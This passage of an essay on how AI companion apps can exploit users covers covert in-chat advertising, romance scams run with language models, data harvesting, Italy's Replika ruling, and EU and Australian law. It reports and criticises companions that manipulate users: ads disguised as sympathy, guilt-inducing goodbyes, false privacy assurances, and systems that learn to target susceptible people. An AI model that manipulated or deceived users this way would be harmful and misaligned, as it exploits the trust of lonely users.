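Figueroa wants the law to prohibit undisclosed promotion in companion chats. He argues that people talk to a companion expecting comfort or understanding, and judge what it says accordingly. An advertisement in the same affectionate tone takes advantage of that expectation, even if its claims about the product are true. In one of his examples, a user says they feel insecure, and the companion responds with sympathy and recommends a beauty product, giving no cue that it is now selling something.

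His proposal contains two rules. One bans undisclosed promotion, which would still allow the companion to recommend the beauty product under a "sponsored" label. The other says that dialogue should contain no advertising and that providers should not attribute any to the persona. The stricter rule seems better for companions, because a label tells users that somebody paid for the recommendation but doesn't remove the influence of hearing it from a character they love. Erickson adds that a company should keep advertising out of replies if it cannot reliably separate paid recommendations from ordinary ones.

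A ban would mainly hurt people who use free versions, which advertising helps to pay for. The harm need not be large, because providers could still show banner ads or play video ads between chats.

Figueroa acknowledges that companion apps had not fully adopted conversational advertising when he wrote. Some ads inside chats now match the subject of the conversation, but no one seems to have caught a companion passing off another company's paid advertisement as its own advice. A persona has already helped to sell its own provider's subscription, however, as in Boine's example of the blurred selfie, and a rule that covered only outside advertisers would miss that.

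A covert advertisement is manipulative because it hides a fact that the user would want to consider. It is also exploitative if the provider gains unfairly from the user's trust. If a companion secretly promotes a decent mattress at the normal price to someone who needs one, the user has been misled but may have lost little. If it sells an insecure user a useless cream, the provider profits from that insecurity.

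### What the large chatbot companies do

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. In January 2026, the company announced a test of ads for Americans on ChatGPT's free and $8-a-month tiers, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion by the end of August. By 21 October, the ad business covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

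Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* that OpenAI chooses ads based on the current conversation, not past chats or memories. At launch, OpenAI said that advertisers would not see users' chats and that ads could not appear near sensitive or regulated topics such as health, mental health or politics. In April, it stopped automatically blocking ads in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice.

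OpenAI has kept a ban on ads in sensitive personal conversations. Its *Ad policies* (2026), updated on 20 November, prohibit ads where a user shows unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT or discloses grief, loneliness or serious financial hardship. Ads may not imitate ChatGPT's voice, and adult companion apps may not advertise on ChatGPT.

Outsiders have not shown how well the company enforces this. SE Ranking, a firm that sells advertising data, tested 50,006 commercial prompts in July and found ads on 28.69% of those about healthcare. But Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026) points out that the prompts were shopping-type questions, not personal conversations about health, so the result does not show that OpenAI broke its rules.

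Anthropic said in *Claude is a space to think* that Claude would remain free of ads, including sponsored links beside a conversation.

OpenAI's advertising policy would be very restrictive for a companion provider. ChatGPT can exclude lonely and dependent users from advertising and still have more than a billion people asking about holidays and software. On a companion app, people talk largely about loneliness, attachment and sex, all of which the policy excludes, so a provider that adopted it would have to give up advertising in many of its longest conversations. The provider could also apply the rule to its own sales prompts, so that Ben would receive no offers on the nights when he was most likely to regret accepting them.

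### Criminals who use chatbots for romance fraud

The psychologist Elaine Kasket has described AI relationships as "corporate romance scams". Providers and scammers both earn money from simulated affection, but the comparison hides important differences. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, a study of criminal romance scams, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 people who had worked in or around scam operations, mostly in Southeast Asia.

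The fraud has three stages. Workers first contact large numbers of strangers and pursue those who seem to have money and be easy to manipulate, for example because they are lonely. They then spend weeks or months building a friendship or romance. Finally, senior staff persuade the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform, which displays invented profits. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of staff worked on the first two stages, which consist largely of text messages. Language models are already widely used for this work.

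Gressel and colleagues also ran a week-long experiment in which 22 participants exchanged messages with two partners they thought were human, one of which was a language model. Participants trusted the model more and complied with its requests 46% of the time, compared with 18% for the human operators. Widely used safety filters detected none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless. The sample was tiny, but the result suggests that within days people can trust a chatbot enough to do what it asks.

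Companion users normally know that the character is software and that a company is charging for it, and they get a working product for their money. The victim of an investment scam is wrong about who is writing, why, and what the money buys. Whether the price was fair doesn't matter in that case, because the investment does not exist. A companion provider comes closer to fraud if it lies about what a subscription includes, but charging a high price for a real service is a different wrong.

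The scam can involve coercion too. When victims try to withdraw their money, the scammers may freeze the account and demand an invented fee. Victims who pay for fear of losing their savings have given in to a threat, even though the savings are already gone. Many of the people sending the affectionate messages were themselves trafficked to the compounds, where managers threaten them with violence if they miss their quotas.

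## Surveillance, personal data and systems users cannot inspect

Romance scammers spend weeks getting to know a victim. A companion provider can learn as much about its users with far less effort, because they confide in the character and the app stores what they say.

### What companions collect

Brigham, Qin and Kohno (2026), in *Examining Risks in the AI Companion Application Ecosystem*, identified 489 companion apps in Apple's and Google's app stores. In December 2025 they tried 30 of them, the ten most reviewed and twenty chosen at random, with half of those twenty coming from the rest of the most-reviewed tenth. They also read the 27 privacy policies they could find. Ma, He and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Human-AI Romantic Relationships*, interviewed 17 adults who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion and reviewed the 14 platforms they had used. The table combines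 these findings with one from the five-app audit by Rauh and colleagues.

| Information | How providers get it |
|---|---|
| Conversations | 19 of 27 providers disclose in their privacy policies that they collect them |
| Images | 19 of 27 disclose that they collect pictures users upload or generate |
| Voice | 10 of 14 platforms offer voice calls |
| Sexual and romantic interests | 7 of 30 apps ask, and BALA AI's options include "secret affair" and "domination" |
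| Mental health | Replika asks about it in a survey at sign-up |
| Habits of use | 18 of 30 apps declare that they record actions such as opening the app, tapping and scrolling |

Providers can also infer things they never ask about. A man who searches an app for boyfriends has probably revealed his sexual orientation, and the times he opens it may show that he sleeps badly. Apple's privacy labels have a category for sensitive information, which includes sexual orientation. Brigham and colleagues found that only one of the apps that asked about orientation or sexual interests declared this category.

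Some apps reward users for disclosing more. Linky gives them in-app currency for uploading photos and supplying their height, weight and occupation, and PolyBuzz sells its currency at a steep discount to users who link a credit card. Apps also encourage disclosure in less direct ways. Rauh and colleagues noticed that some entries in the diary of Replika's character seemed to lead the user towards more personal subjects. Linky suggested that the user turn off their VPN, a tool that hides a person's location.

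Eleven providers warn users against putting personal information in chats, at least if they don't agree to its use. Tolan, which describes its characters as friends, states in its policy that users "must not submit Input" containing personal data. Nobody could follow that rule and still talk to the character as a friend. The rule does little to protect users, but it may help the company blame them if something goes wrong.

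Attachment makes people less careful about what they disclose. Ma and colleagues interviewed 17 people, all of whom became more open as they grew closer to their companion. Thirteen disclosed personal details, including sexual experiences, traumatic memories, money and medical conditions. Some also passed on gossip about other people without their consent. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited mostly from online forums, so these proportions may not hold for users in general.

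The characters sometimes affected what users disclosed. One woman told ChatGPT that she wanted to send it a photo of herself but was worried about privacy. It replied that it would not store the picture, and she sent one. OpenAI controls storage, so the character could not guarantee this. Another participant's companion on Character.AI told him not to send pictures of his face.

### Where the information goes

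Most users want the app to remember what they tell it, since a character that has forgotten a bereavement is not much comfort. But memory also makes data harder to delete. A Nomi user told Ma and colleagues that the only real way to erase his chat history was to delete the character, so he could regain his privacy only by losing his companion. Another participant deleted her account on a different app and kept getting promotional texts from it.

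Providers may also train models on conversations. Nine of the providers that Brigham and colleagues studied state that they train on material from users, and fourteen use vaguer wording, such as "improving our services". Only Grok's policies described a way to refuse training and keep using the app.

Some information goes to other companies. Character.AI declared in Apple's store that it collects 18 types of data and uses six of them to track people across other companies' apps and websites. Chai declared in Google's store that it shares 11 types. These declarations don't show that either company shares intimate conversations. The most commonly shared type across apps was a device identifier, which lets an advertising firm recognise the same phone elsewhere. EVA AI sends pictures from its chats to an outside service that identifies the objects in them, but says it keeps "private images" to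 itself.

Rauh and colleagues found that Linky and Nomi reserved the right to use data for "any purpose". They argue that this breaches the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which requires companies to specify the purposes for which they collect personal data. HiWaifu didn't make clear whether it shared users' messages with third parties, and Paradot didn't make clear how far users could control tracking. Users who accepted these terms could not have known what they were accepting, though this doesn't prove that the four companies did anything objectionable with the data.

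One Nomi user trusted the company because he had talked to its chief executive on the chat platform Discord and heard that the data was encrypted. Encryption can keep outsiders from reading stored chats, but it does not restrict what the company does with them. A chief executive's good intentions also protect users only while he runs the company. Character.AI's users learned in 2026 that their chat histories could pass to a new owner in a bankruptcy auction.

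Outsiders can get hold of the data too. In October 2025 the news site Cybernews reported that the maker of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server unprotected, which exposed about 43 million messages from some 400,000 users. Exposure was the most common fear among the people Ma and colleagues interviewed. One man worried about users who had discovered through a companion that they were gay and had not told their families. The makers of three of the 30 apps in the larger study declared that the apps did not encrypt data at all.

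### Italy's case against Replika

The most detailed official account of how a companion provider handled data comes from the Italian data protection authority (Garante privacy). Its order in February 2023 led Luka to remove Replika's erotic role-play. *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (Garante privacy, 2025) sets out the authority's final findings, which concern Replika as it was on 2 February 2023.

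Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal grounds for using personal data, such as the person's consent or the need to carry out a contract. Luka's privacy policy mentioned consent, the service users had requested and anything else the law authorised, but didn't match any of these to a particular use. The policy gave no ground for using data to develop the language model. The regulator concluded that Luka had failed to identify its legal grounds.

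It also found that the policy did not adequately explain how Luka handled data. Luka had published it only in English, did not say how long it would keep data, and did not distinguish between using chats to run the character and using them to improve the model. The policy's wording on data transfers to the United States contradicted what the company later told the regulator.

Luka said Replika was for adults, but at sign-up it asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Users who said they were children could carry on talking. The regulator held that Luka had therefore exposed minors to unsuitable replies and collected data it did not need. The regulator dropped a related charge about children's consent because Luka had not offered the service to children.

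During the investigation, Luka also told the regulator that it fine-tuned its model on users' feedback, together with short snippets of their chats for context. Users could mark a message with reactions such as "love", "funny" or "offensive" and rate their satisfaction with a conversation. Luka said that it removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets before training, and that it did not use conversations for advertising. Training on this kind of feedback is not the same as training for longer sessions.

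Luka did not answer the formal charges the regulator sent in February 2024. By then it had added an age check, and that month it published a policy that gave a legal ground for each use of personal data. The regulator accepted that the policy corrected the first failing, but still found gaps in April 2025. The policy was still only in English, and a child who had signed up with a false birth date could later enter the real one and keep using the app.

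The published decision omits the passages on the penalty. The press release, Garante privacy's *AI*, gives the fine as €5 million, announces a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model, and notes that an appeal is pending. The fine may be overturned. In March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the same regulator's €15 million fine against OpenAI, almost entirely on one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). A similar ruling in Luka's case would not necessarily mean that its privacy policy had been adequate.

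### Consent, fair exchange and leverage

A companion app provider can collect data without valid consent, give users too little in return for it, or use what someone disclosed as leverage over them. Critics often call all three data exploitation, but they are separate wrongs. A provider can commit any of them without the others, and the evidence for each is very different.

Collecting data without valid consent wrongs people by taking away their control over who knows what about them, but it is not always exploitation. A company that secretly kept every chat and never looked at them would wrong its users and gain nothing. Chattee Chat likewise put people at risk by leaving a server exposed but did not benefit from it, so the company was careless rather than exploitative.

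The best evidence for this wrong is indirect. The Italian regulator found that Luka had not identified its legal grounds for using personal data. That does not establish that users had not consented, since the law allows some uses without consent. Still, a user who agreed to Replika's policy in 2022 could not have given informed consent to model training that the policy did not explain. The woman who sent ChatGPT her photo also relied on an assurance that the character was in no position to give.

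Luka argued to the regulator in 2023 that because users share sensitive information spontaneously, sharing it counts as explicit consent. The decision does not rule on this point, but the argument seems weak. A woman who tells a character about her depression wants a sympathetic reply, but that doesn't mean she agrees to anything else the company might do with the message. Such disclosures also aren't always spontaneous. By November 2025, Replika was asking new users about their mental health before they had said anything to the character.

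An unfair exchange is exploitation in the ordinary sense, except that the user gives data instead of money. Companies do trade with users for their data, as Linky's payments for photos show. It is harder to say whether these trades are unfair, because nobody knows the fair price of a year of intimate conversation. Character.AI's auction gives a rough idea of what a buyer might pay. The opening offer came to less than 50 cents an account, based on the state attorneys general's count of the American accounts involved. At that price, a user who gets a free companion in return for their data seems to be getting a very good deal.

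But the sale price reflects only what the buyer hopes to gain, not what the user could lose if the chats became public, which might be a job or a marriage. Under Alan Wertheimer's test, a fair price is one that well-informed people under no special pressure would agree to, so it can take those losses into account. An auditor could offer Linky's coins to people who had never used the app, after explaining what the company might do with their photos, and see how many accepted. If most of them refused and most people attached to a character agreed, the attachment would be letting the company get photos for fewer coins than it would otherwise have to offer. No one seems to have run such a test, so unfair exchange remains a plausible but undocumented charge against some apps.

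Using disclosures as leverage is the most serious of the three wrongs, and it can take two forms. The first is blackmail. If a provider threatened to send a married man's chat transcripts to his wife unless he renewed his subscription, it would be coercing him on any of the main philosophical accounts of coercion, and exploiting him too. The second is using what users confide to sell them things, as when a provider times its offers to a lonely user's worst nights. This involves no threat, but it is exploitation if the provider's gain is unfair.

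There seems to be no documented case of a companion provider using people's secrets for blackmail or targeted selling. The people Ma and colleagues interviewed feared misuse but did not describe experiencing it. One man trusted his companion more than a human partner because the companion would never use his secrets "for his own purposes". He was probably right about the character, but the company that stores his secrets has its own interests. It still has less motive for blackmail than a bitter former partner, and a single proven case could ruin it. Targeted selling is much more likely, because it pays a little each time and hardly anyone would notice. It is already technically possible, since most of the customer assistants that Jiang and colleagues tested used people's troubles to steer them.

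### What users cannot see

Targeted selling would be hard to notice because users of companion apps can't see what the provider has tuned the system to achieve, what it records or how it uses those records. Ben, the imaginary subscriber who got his $5 call offers just after writing something despairing, is an example.

Ben doesn't know what the provider tuned his companion for. A warm reply might come from a model trained to improve his mood, to earn a high rating or to bring him back tomorrow, and he can't tell which from any one message because the words could be identical. Over a year, the difference between these goals could matter a great deal to him. Knox and colleagues point out that even a system built to give people what they want may serve them badly, like someone who hands a cigarette to a smoker trying to quit. Replika's privacy policy didn't explain to users how pressing "love"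 could shape the model, and the details came out because a regulator asked.

Ben also doesn't know which experiments he is in. If the provider tests a character that sulks when users leave on half its subscribers, including Ben, he sees only that version and may take the sulking for her personality. Comparing his chats with a friend's would not help much, because their characters have different histories and a language model words its replies differently each time.

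Finally, he can't tell from his phone why a message came when it did. Suppose an offer arrives at 11 p.m., after he has written that he can't face the weekend. The app may send offers at 11 every night, at random, or whenever someone has been online for an hour, or it may have detected his distress.

Ben could keep a diary. Suppose he gets ten offers in a month of thirty nights, never more than one a night, and ten of those nights are bad. If the timing is random, three or four offers should fall on bad nights. Ben counts six. The chance of six or more is only about 4%, so he has some reason to be suspicious. But if 1,000 subscribers had the same number of offers and bad nights, and the timing was random for all of them, about 39 would see a cluster at least as large as his. Ben also spends longer on the app when he is miserable, so a rule that sends offers after an hour online would produce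 the same pattern without detecting distress. Ben can't work out which rule is in use from his diary, however long he keeps it, but the provider can look it up.

One woman whom Ma and colleagues interviewed got shopping recommendations that echoed her recent chats with her AI partner, and she worried that apps were sharing her data. Nothing visible to her would show whether they were, or whether she had searched for the same products elsewhere and forgotten.

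Users are in a weaker position when they can't see how an app works or what it does with their data. Ben can't bargain over his data, for instance by asking for a discount if the provider trains on his chats, because he doesn't know whether it does. European law gives him a right to object to some uses, but he can hardly object to a use he has never heard of. And if he complains that the app exploits his bad nights, the provider can call it a coincidence, and he has no evidence that it isn't.

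A provider can keep a system secret without exploiting anyone. Businesses commonly keep trade secrets, and revealing exactly how safety filters work would help people evade them. A provider may also be unable to explain why a large model chose one word over another. But it can say what it rewards in training and what triggers a sales message, since people at the company decided both. When those decisions are secret, customers put up much less resistance to an exploitative provider than they otherwise would. Secrecy also hurts honest providers, who can't easily show that they time their offers at random.

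### Whether privacy notices are enough

Providers might answer that users need only read the privacy policy, and that any gaps in it are a reason to write a better one. This is partly right. The woman who had sent ChatGPT her photo later found a setting that let her stop OpenAI from training on her chats, and she used it. She said she felt "as if I had been deceived all along", because the setting was "hidden away in a corner". A clearer notice would have let her choose sooner. Published policies also help regulators, who can compare them with what a company does.

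A privacy notice can do only so much, because users accept it when they sign up, before they are attached to the character or have much idea what they will tell it. They may make their most important disclosures a year later, when they have forgotten the policy and the character is telling them there is nothing to worry about. Some laws now require reminders that the character is an AI, but those reminders don't explain where users' photos go.

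A provider could put notices where users need them, such as a request for permission before storing a photo or a line under each offer explaining what triggered it. "You are seeing this because you have been online for an hour" would answer Ben's question about that offer. But he would have to trust that the explanation was true unless an outsider with access to the company's records had checked it.

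However clear a privacy notice is, users must still accept the terms or give up the companion. One woman told Ma and colleagues that she could have privacy or talk to her companion, and would choose her companion "over privacy every single day". She understood the trade and thought it worthwhile, so on Ferguson's view her consent might make the trade permissible, but a clearer notice would not have given her better terms.

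## How consumer, contract and AI law draw the line

A user who accepts bad terms to avoid losing a companion has agreed to them, but the terms may still be open to legal challenge. Consumer and contract law have separate rules for sellers who threaten people, misuse power over them, or profit from a weakness they know about. Most of these rules are older than companion apps, and judges developed some of them in disputes over houses and marriages. Newer AI laws cover a narrower set of harms.

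### Aggressive selling in European consumer law

The European Union's main rule on sales pressure is in the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). Under Article 8, a commercial practice is aggressive, and therefore illegal, if the trader uses harassment, coercion or undue influence in a way that significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice. The practice must also lead, or be likely to lead, the consumer to make a decision about the product that they would not otherwise have made.

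The directive counts physical force as coercion but does not otherwise define the term. It defines undue influence as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure that significantly limits their ability to make an informed decision. The trader need not use or threaten force. A provider that told a subscriber to pay or lose the character could fall under either heading, so a regulator would not first have to settle the philosophers' argument about baselines.

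Article 9 lists five things to consider when deciding whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence. The examples below are invented.

| Factor in Article 9 | Possible example on a companion app |
|---|---|
| Timing, location, nature or persistence | Sending offers just after a user has written something despairing |
| Threatening or abusive language or behaviour | A character that insults a user for refusing to upgrade |
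| Exploiting a known misfortune that impairs the consumer's judgement | Offering an expensive call to a man who has just described his wife's death |
| Onerous or disproportionate barriers to ending a contract or switching | Making users argue with the character before they can cancel |
| Threatening action that the trader cannot legally take | Threatening to send a user's chats to his employer |

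The third factor is the closest of the five to the philosophers' idea of exploitation. The misfortune must be grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement, and the trader must know about it and use it to influence the decision. The widower who told his companion late at night that he had nobody else was then offered a $60 call. His grief may well have impaired his judgement, but it is less clear that the company knew about it, since he told the character and perhaps no employee read the message. The company arguably knew about his grief and used it if its software detects distress and times offers to it, but it did not use his grief if it sends offers at random.

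The directive prohibits misleading people about a price or how the trader calculates it, but it does not require the price to be fair. A separate EU rule requires online sellers to tell customers when software has personalised a price. If the company charged the widower twelve times what others pay and told him so, the price alone would not break the directive, though it would be the main objection on Wertheimer's account of exploitation.

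Regulators normally judge a practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. This could count against lonely users, since a circumspect person might ignore a plea from software. But if a trader directs a practice at a particular group, regulators consider its effect on an average member of that group. If Muldoon and Parke are right that Luka's adverts for Replika targeted lonely men, regulators might apply this test to those adverts. The directive also protects people who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could have foreseen the effect on them. That list doesn't include loneliness, but the European Commission's 2021 guidance on the directive also recognises vulnerabilities that depend on a person's situation.

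The rules apply to decisions about buying, paying for, keeping or giving up a product, and about using rights under a contract. Cancelling a subscription clearly qualifies. A free user's decision to keep chatting for another minute after a guilt-inducing goodbye is a less obvious case, but the 2021 guidance includes decisions to continue using a service.

A court or regulator can order a trader to stop an unfair practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence, so someone who records a character pressing users to pay doesn't have to find out whether the company planned it. Authorities can also make traders supply evidence for factual claims, such as a promise of "infinite" memory. Since 2022, an amendment has given individual consumers remedies such as compensation and, in some cases, ending the contract.

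### A house bought in a false crisis

Courts use contract law and the related rules of equity to decide whether an agreement or gift should stand. Two Australian cases are especially relevant to AI companions because they involve people who gave up money or rights in a romantic relationship. Australian Contract Law's *Louth v Diprose*, an online account of the first case, quotes the judgments at length.

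Louis Diprose, a solicitor, was infatuated with Carol Louth, who had turned down his marriage proposal. He moved to Adelaide mainly because she was there, wrote her love poems and paid some of her bills. She was renting a house cheaply from her brother-in-law, and told Diprose that she was about to lose it and would kill herself if she did. In fact, her brother-in-law had only suggested that she might pay more rent or put her name on a housing list. In 1985 Diprose agreed to buy the house for $58,000 and, because she insisted, put it in her name. When their relationship deteriorated about three years later, he asked for the house and she refused.

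The trial judge found that Louth had manufactured an "atmosphere of crisis", and in 1992 the High Court upheld Diprose's claim by six judges to one. Justice Brennan said that setting aside such a gift is ordinarily justified when the recipient knows the relationship puts the giver at a special disadvantage and exploits this, and the giver becomes unable to make a worthwhile judgement about their own interests. Justice Deane added that courts do not intervene merely to save people from their own foolishness. In his view, Louth had used Diprose's love and her own deceit to manipulate him, and had deliberately created much of the vulnerability she exploited.

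Louth had talked of suicide, but the High Court decided the case on unconscionable conduct, not duress. Diprose had to show only that she had knowingly taken advantage of his dependence, not that she had threatened him.

A companion could create a similar crisis. Suppose the widower's companion tells him that the company will erase her at midnight unless he buys a $2,000 lifetime plan, when the company doesn't plan to erase her. If the company wrote that message, or kept using it after learning how it affected people like him, his claim would resemble Diprose's. The amount also matters, because the judges relied partly on how improvident Diprose's gift was. A court would find it harder to infer from a single $60 call that the widower had lost sight of his own interests.

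Justice Toohey, who dissented, pointed out that Louth had never misled Diprose about her feelings, that Diprose was a solicitor who understood what he was doing, and that buying the house was his idea. A provider could make a similar defence by citing its notices that the character is fictional. But this defence seems weaker than Louth's, because companions often tell users "I love you" and Louth did not say that to Diprose.

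The companion that threatened suicide when a young woman tried to leave told a story similar to Louth's, but no one obtained a house as a result. If the provider gained nothing from the threat, there would be no gift or payment for a court to order returned, though the woman might have a different claim for the distress the threat caused.

### An ultimatum before a wedding

The second case is *Thorne v Kennedy* (2017), in which the High Court of Australia explained how duress, undue influence and unconscionable conduct differ. Ms Thorne and Mr Kennedy (both names are pseudonyms) met online in 2006. She was 36, lived in the Middle East and had no substantial assets. He was a 67-year-old Australian property developer worth at least $18 million. She moved to Australia to marry him, and he flew her parents and sister there for the wedding.

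About eleven days before the ceremony, Kennedy told Thorne that the wedding would not go ahead unless she signed an agreement. She first learned its contents from an independent solicitor the next day. She would get nothing if they separated within three years, and $50,000 if they separated later without children. The solicitor told her not to sign, and Thorne understood her to mean that it was the worst agreement the solicitor had ever seen. Thorne signed it four days before the wedding and signed a nearly identical one afterwards. They separated in 2011.

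Duress concerns the type of pressure one side applies. The victim need not lose the ability to choose, and usually knows "only too well" what they are doing. Early common law required an unlawful threat to the victim's body. An appeal court in New South Wales has held that duress still requires actual or threatened unlawful conduct of some kind, but the High Court left open whether that is correct.

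Undue influence concerns whether the weaker party chose freely. They must have substantially subordinated their will to the other person's, though they need not have lost it entirely. Pressure is only one way this can happen, and it does not have to be improper. Courts presume undue influence in certain relationships, such as doctor and patient, if ordinary motives cannot explain the transaction. The stronger party can then try to prove that the choice was free. Judges have refused to extend this presumption to all engaged couples, but it can also arise when one person has in fact come to depend on another who holds a position of influence.

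Unconscionable conduct concerns how the stronger party uses the other's weakness, so the weaker party can have a claim even if their choice was independent and voluntary. They must have been at a special disadvantage that seriously affected their ability to judge their own interests, and the stronger party must have taken unfair advantage of it. Generally, the claim also requires that the stronger party knew or ought to have known about the disadvantage.

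The court set both agreements aside for undue influence and unconscionable conduct. Thorne would have lost her home and her right to stay in Australia if the relationship had ended, and she believed she had no choice but to sign. Kennedy knew about her situation and had partly created it, including the urgency. Justice Nettle agreed with the result but would have been inclined to find duress but for the New South Wales decision.

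Suppose a provider tells a two-year subscriber that they will lose the character unless they accept a five-year contract at three times the price by Friday. If the provider is legally free to end the service, the New South Wales rule excludes duress. The subscriber would have a better case for duress if they had already bought a lifetime subscription, because the provider would be threatening to break a contract. To prove undue influence, they would have to show that their dependence left them unable to make a free choice. To prove unconscionable conduct, they could admit they chose freely and argue that the provider took advantage of a dependence it knew about.

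This division helps with Garnett's case of the lover facing an ultimatum, which is hard to call coercion when judged against a moral baseline. Thorne had no right to a wedding, but the court could still protect her because undue influence doesn't depend on whether the threatened act is wrongful.

Thorne's solicitor had explained what was wrong with the agreement, but the court still set it aside. The judges treated her decision to sign despite that advice as a possible sign that she was not acting freely. By the same reasoning, a clear notice on a payment screen would help a provider show that a user was informed, but would not necessarily show that the user chose freely.

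*Kakavas v Crown Melbourne* (2013) is an important precedent that favours providers. Australia's High Court rejected a claim by a gambler who had lost about $20 million at a casino and said that it had exploited his addiction. The judges held that indifference to a customer's interests was not enough and required a "predatory state of mind". A provider that sells to everyone on the same terms could rely on this case, but that would be harder for one that detects lonely users and treats them differently.

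Cost is a further obstacle. Few people would go to court over a $60 call, and a successful claim would refund one user without changing the app.

### What the EU AI Act prohibits

Unlike the Australian rules, the EU's AI Act can keep a harmful system off the market. Its prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. Article 5(1)(a) covers manipulation and deception, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of certain vulnerabilities. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* set out the Commission's interpretation of both, but they do not bind courts.

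Article 5(1)(a) applies if all of the following are true:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
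4. The resulting behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or "a specific social or economic situation", even if they use no manipulative technique. The system must also materially distort the person's behaviour, or aim to, and the same significant-harm condition applies. The provision does not require proof that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because the law assumes that people in these groups are less able to protect themselves.

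On the Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system can break the rule by using manipulative techniques it learned from its training data, or because people rated them more highly. This closely matches the experiments by Williams and colleagues, in which a chatbot learned to single out susceptible users. The Commission exempts "merely incidental" manipulation if the provider has taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm. A provider that never checks what its companion has learned would find it hard to use this exception.

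The rule can also apply when people notice the influence but cannot resist it. Awareness alone would not exclude the user who hated how ChatGPT could "seduce" them into resubscribing.

### Whether ordinary loneliness is covered

The Commission's guidelines exclude loneliness from Article 5(1)(b) because anyone can be lonely. Under the guidelines, a social or economic situation must be specific, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority, though it can be temporary, as with unemployment or heavy debt. Exploiting someone's loneliness may still fall under Article 5(1)(a) if the AI system uses manipulative or deceptive techniques.

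People who are susceptible to companions therefore get unequal protection, depending on what makes them vulnerable. Article 5(1)(b) may cover a child, a person with a long-term mental impairment or a user with serious debts. It usually does not cover someone who is lonely or has low self-esteem, unless they also belong to a protected group. The widower might qualify if old age had reduced his ability to judge the offer, but his wife's death alone would not qualify him.

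This is a reasonable way to write a prohibition, since regulators can check debts and ages more easily than loneliness. But it fits companion apps badly, because loneliness is one of the main reasons people use them.

In most companion cases, significant harm is the harder condition to meet. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers how severe and lasting it is, whether it accumulates, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission says the prohibitions should be read narrowly because the fines are so large.

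As an example of psychological harm relevant to Article 5(1)(a), the Commission's guidelines describe a companion app that uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it, encourages addiction-like behaviour and may contribute to suicidal behaviour. In another example, a companion app has human-like features that make it more appealing and keep people engaged, but it is not prohibited because it does not otherwise manipulate them in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence. A warm personality is therefore lawful in itself, and a regulator would have to show how the app affected users.

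By this standard, the goodbyes in the farewell study probably do not break Article 5. Several are manipulative, but an extra 82 seconds of chatting is not significant harm. A regulator would have a stronger case if it showed that the same tactics, repeated nightly, kept dependent users from sleeping or from leaving for good. Children would be easier to protect, because harm that is minor for adults may be significant for them. The Commission mentions systems that simulate human emotions and foster unhealthy attachment in children.

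Another of the Commission's examples resembles the case of Ben, the imaginary subscriber who received offers when he was in despair. In it, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are more likely to buy. The guidelines classify this as manipulation. But Ben lost about $20 a month, which is unlikely to be significant harm unless he was very poor. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive does not require significant harm, so it is more promising for small, repeated sales to lonely people. A regulator can also use both laws against the same practice.

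### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, which would repeal that directive and re-enact its substance as a regulation that applies directly in every member state. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) counts nearly twenty new obligations in a chapter on digital fairness. When the proposal came out, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, had not yet taken positions on it, so none of it was law.

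The proposal includes rules on manipulative design, addictive features, subscriptions and personalised prices, all of which are relevant to companion apps. Users would be able to turn off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) of European Digital Rights, which campaigns for stronger rules, welcomes the new prohibitions but argues that the proposal still leaves too much to users. This criticism is especially persuasive for companion apps, because someone who feels guilty about logging off may also feel guilty about switching off the messages that cause the guilt. A protective default would therefore probably help more than an optional setting.

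In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026), Sibony, Esposito and colleagues find significant advances in the proposal but think parts of the text need clarification or improvement. They leave open whether it would protect consumers well from personalised pricing, which would include charging Ben more because he is lonely.

### Unfairness and deception in American law

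The United States has no general law on manipulative AI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer regulator, relies on a ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something that matters to their decision. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. A false promise that a companion will remember everything could be deceptive. A companion that says "I miss you" is a harder case, because a reasonable user may know that the character is invented.

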